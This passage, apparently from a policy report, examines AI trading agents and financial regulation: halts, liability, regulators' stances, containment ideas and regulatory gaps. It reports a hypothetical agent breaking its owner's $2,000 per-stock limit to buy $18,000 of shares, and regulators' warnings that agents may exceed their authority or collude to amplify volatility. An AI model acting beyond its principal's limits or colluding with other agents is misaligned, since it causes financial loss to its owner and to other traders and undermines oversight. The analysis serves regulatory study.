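Supporters of trading halts argue that a pause gives buyers time to return and everyone time to check the news. Critics argue that the threshold for a halt draws the price towards it, which researchers call the *magnet effect*. If the index is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, anyone who needs to sell today has a reason to sell now, and those sales help push the index down to the threshold. The finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this argument mathematically in 1994.

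China's stock market seems to have shown the magnet effect in January 2016. New rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, prices hit the first threshold and then fell through the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rules that week. But the thresholds were very close together and investors were already nervous, so the market might have fallen by as much without the rules.

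The US halt has a better record. It stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. The index recovered to close about 5% down on 18 March, but it closed more than 7% down on the other three days. The pauses did not reverse the falls on those three days, and nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them.

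The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the width of the price bands for single stocks. However, the exchanges that run the LULD Plan were reviewing their own system, and bands that suit today's traders may not suit a market with many more AI agents. The AFM thinks regulators should reassess whether market infrastructure is still calibrated for increasingly autonomous models.

AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger or weaker. Language models were probably trained on text about these thresholds, so an agent could try to sell before a halt, but one that takes four minutes to decide may be too slow. The simulated crashes don't show which is more likely, because the researchers didn't tell the models that trading could be paused.

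## What regulators require and who answers for an agent's trades

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can fine or sue it. When it trades badly, the account owner bears the loss first, but may be able to recover some of it from someone else. The law is fairly clear about professional firms, but much less clear about a retail customer whose own agent ignores its instructions.

| Party | What it answers for today | What is unsettled |
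|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own losses, and fines if its controls were poor | How to prove intent when an agent manipulates a price |
| Senior manager | In Britain, failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach | What is reasonable for an agent whose behaviour changes |
| Broker | Its checks on orders, and any advice or agent it supplies | Whether it must notice that a customer's agent has gone too far |
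| Retail customer | Trades made with the access they gave the agent | Trades that broke their instructions |
| Model's maker | What its contract promises, and financial rules if its product does something regulated | When a general-purpose model becomes a regulated product |

### When a firm's agent trades badly

A regulator can punish a firm for poor controls without showing that anyone meant to cause harm. Citigroup and Knight Capital would probably have faced the same charges if an AI agent had sent their orders.

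Buying the agent from another company doesn't shift this responsibility. The FCA set out its expectations for firms that use agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whoever built the system. They must show that they understand how much autonomy it has and what controls it needs, including under stress. The EU's RTS 6 also keeps a firm fully responsible for trading software it buys, and the AFM takes the same view of self-learning models. A firm could sue its supplier, but software contracts commonly cap damages at around the fees paid, which may be tiny compared with a trading loss.

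The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. The framework suggests matching the strength of a bank's controls to the damage an agent could do, not to how advanced the agent is. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners are to treat AI as part of existing risks, such as credit and compliance.

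Britain also holds individual managers responsible. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) quotes the FCA's David Geale, from a parliamentary report, as saying that they are "on the hook" when AI harms consumers. But to penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach, the regulator must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who tested the agent and gave it a hard loss limit would have a good defence. What counts as reasonable is less clear when a supplier updates the model overnight and the agent starts trading differently.

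In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. None of the firms that responded to the Mills review wanted a different system of accountability, but many were still working out how to comply with the current one as they automate more.

### One customer's $9,000 loss

Suppose a customer has $20,000 in a brokerage account and connects an agent to it that runs on a general-purpose language model. She tells the agent to put no more than $2,000 into any one stock. The agent reads a false headline and buys $18,000 of a small company's shares. The price then halves and she loses $9,000, $8,000 of it because the agent exceeded her limit.

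The seller of the shares will almost certainly keep the customer's money. Exchanges cancel trades made far from the market price, but the agent paid the market price. Since 2000, US law has recognised contracts that an "electronic agent" makes without a person reviewing them, provided its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The customer could argue that the purchase is not attributable to her because the agent broke her $2,000 limit. But she gave it access to the account, and the seller had no way of knowing about the limit.

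In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled in *Quoine v B2C2* that a crypto exchange had no right to reverse trades made after its own software failed. In those trades, a program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. That works for a fixed rule, but nobody writes an LLM agent's decision rule line by line, so a court would need another way to judge what the seller knew.

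In Britain, the customer's chances of compensation depend heavily on who supplied the agent. If her broker supplied it, the broker is bound by the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. She can complain to the broker and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the broker to pay. If she connected her own agent, the broker can reply that it carried out a valid order.

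She could then turn to the model's maker, which may not be a regulated firm. But Albu reports that the FCA says a company that describes itself as a technology provider can still need authorisation for activities such as giving financial advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that an app that only displays information could become a regulated product when its maker gives it new functions. Mills found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

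EU law makes a similar distinction. A company that manages her portfolio through an agent needs a licence and must check that its decisions suit her, while a company that only sells software generally does not. New EU product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses like hers. She would have to rely on national contract or negligence law. The EU's AI Act does not help much either. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading, and The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the Act has created uncertainty about agents in finance.

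In the US, the $18,000 order would pass the broker's credit checks because the money is hers. A US broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, but not when she chooses one herself. It is unclear which case applies when a broker promotes a connection to an outside model and the model picks the stock. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the scope and authority their users intended. It suggested that brokers consider where a person should oversee an agent and how to track what it does. In June 2026, House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents. Courts may be slow to provide answers because US customers usually have to take disputes with brokers to private arbitration, which does not set binding precedents.

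### From monitoring to containment

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He said the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms involved and then to regulators.

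The committee called this sort of approach "wait and see". In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee also wanted AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios that would feed into its broader tests.

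Officials were also becoming less confident in human approval as a safeguard. In May, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) went further, saying that relying on a person for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She based this partly on the speed of AI progress. The length of software task that AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and she thought the pace might have quickened again since then.

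One of two measures Breeden raised for researchers to explore was a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, for use if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. To stop only the faulty agents, an authority would need to know which orders come from them. Otherwise it would have to stop everyone, including the buyers needed in a falling market. EU exchanges must be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, but the identifier doesn't have to name the language model the algorithm uses.

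Her other idea was to build public policy objectives into what agents try to achieve. In its simplest form, a firm would train its agent on

reward = profit − λ × harm to others

where λ sets how much the harm counts. Suppose an agent could make $10,000 by selling into a falling market, at a cost of $50,000 to other traders. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is $5,000 and selling still pays. Any λ above 0.2 makes it a losing choice. But a firm that set λ to zero would earn more than its rivals, so regulators would probably have to impose a minimum. Someone would also have to measure the harm, which depends on what other firms' agents are doing at the same moment.

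According to Jakubowski, Hall was warning by November that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility. The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) two weeks later. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee called for safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence, and said that liability and compensation for bad automated transactions were unresolved.

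The Bank therefore barely changed its assessment of current use in 13 months, but it revised its view of how soon firms might go further and began to consider how to contain agents as well as monitor them.

International bodies have so far issued advice. The FSB consulted on AI adoption in June 2026 and released 12 practices in October, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The title of the Bank of Japan's publication notice, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*, suggests that this version is final. The practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Institutions "should consider" them, according to Hodge (2026) in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, so a firm that ignores them breaks no law. ESMA's February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading, which is also non-binding, tells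 national supervisors how to apply the existing EU rules more consistently.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that a duty to control orders applies equally well to a person, a fixed program or an AI agent. The FCA confirmed in June 2026 that it does not plan AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Mills judged the overall framework sound, and the people and firms he consulted wanted it clarified rather than replaced. Developers released more than 20 frontier models while he worked on the review, so a detailed rule about today's agents could be out of date before it took effect.

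Guidance is easier to revise. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), and it updated the page on 1 December. The trade body UK Finance (2025) wants more clarity about agents but warns against introducing even guidance prematurely. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, so it has an interest in this position, but durable rules are hard to write.

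Breeden questioned whether technology-neutral rules are still enough, since nobody designed them for autonomous agents. The AFM wants supervisors to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It also raises the possibility of new powers for when interactions between models disrupt the market.

The simulated headline crash illustrates why existing duties might not cover those cases. Each agent sold only shares that its owner was entitled to sell, but their combined sales crashed the price. A regulator could fine whoever posted the false headline, but probably not the agents' owners. Even a careful owner could not have known what the other agents would do.

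Regulators who wait for a real crash also risk acting too late. US exchanges began introducing price bands for single stocks in April 2013, almost three years after the flash crash that prompted them. Developers now replace their models every few months, so after a similar delay regulators would be writing rules for agents no longer in use.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Mills defended the framework but also recommended adapting what it covers and strengthening oversight of the whole system, while Breeden has kept the technology-neutral approach but is still reviewing it. Existing duties seem adequate for an agent inside a regulated firm, and guidance on meeting them would probably help more than new duties. The case for new rules is stronger where no regulated firm controls the agent, or where many firms cause the harm together.

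### What falls between the rules

Retail agents are the clearest gap in the rules. RTS 6 requires investment firms to test and limit their trading algorithms, but it does not apply to private customers who use algorithms to trade. Their brokers check orders one account at a time. Suppose 1,500 customers, spread evenly across 15 brokers, each have an agent managing $30,000 of the same stock. If all the agents sold at once, each broker would receive $3 million of sell orders from 100 accounts. The orders would total $45 million across the market, but no broker would have had a reason to block any of them.

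A broker may not know that an agent is trading. The FCA has asked firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This protects the firm, but a determined customer might give the agent a password, which would make the agent harder to detect. The FCA's guidance for consumers describes less restrictive options, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology companies to work on the remaining questions.

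When an agent trades crypto through a program on a blockchain, there may be no broker or other intermediary to check the order or handle a complaint. The EU licenses crypto exchanges, but its rules exclude fully decentralised services, and Britain's full regime for crypto firms does not start until October 2027. The AFM wants authorities to regulate possible unauthorised trading environments before agents spread. DXRG's live run shows that agents can already trade in large numbers outside the brokerage system.

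The third gap is firms' dependence on the same few suppliers. According to 凤凰网, the British survey of AI use found that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about security.

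Britain has a regime for overseeing such suppliers directly, but the Treasury must designate them first. The Treasury Committee asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. As of April, it had designated none. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that Mills wants the FCA to ask for stronger powers over these suppliers, and over specific financial activities even when the provider is not otherwise regulated.

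Designation would address the failure or disruption of a supplier's service, such as a cloud provider going offline, but not a language model that runs perfectly and leads hundreds of agents to sell the same stock. Mills recommended that the FCA build its own AI tools to find patterns that no single firm can see. For trading agents, those tools would also need data on which model was behind each order.
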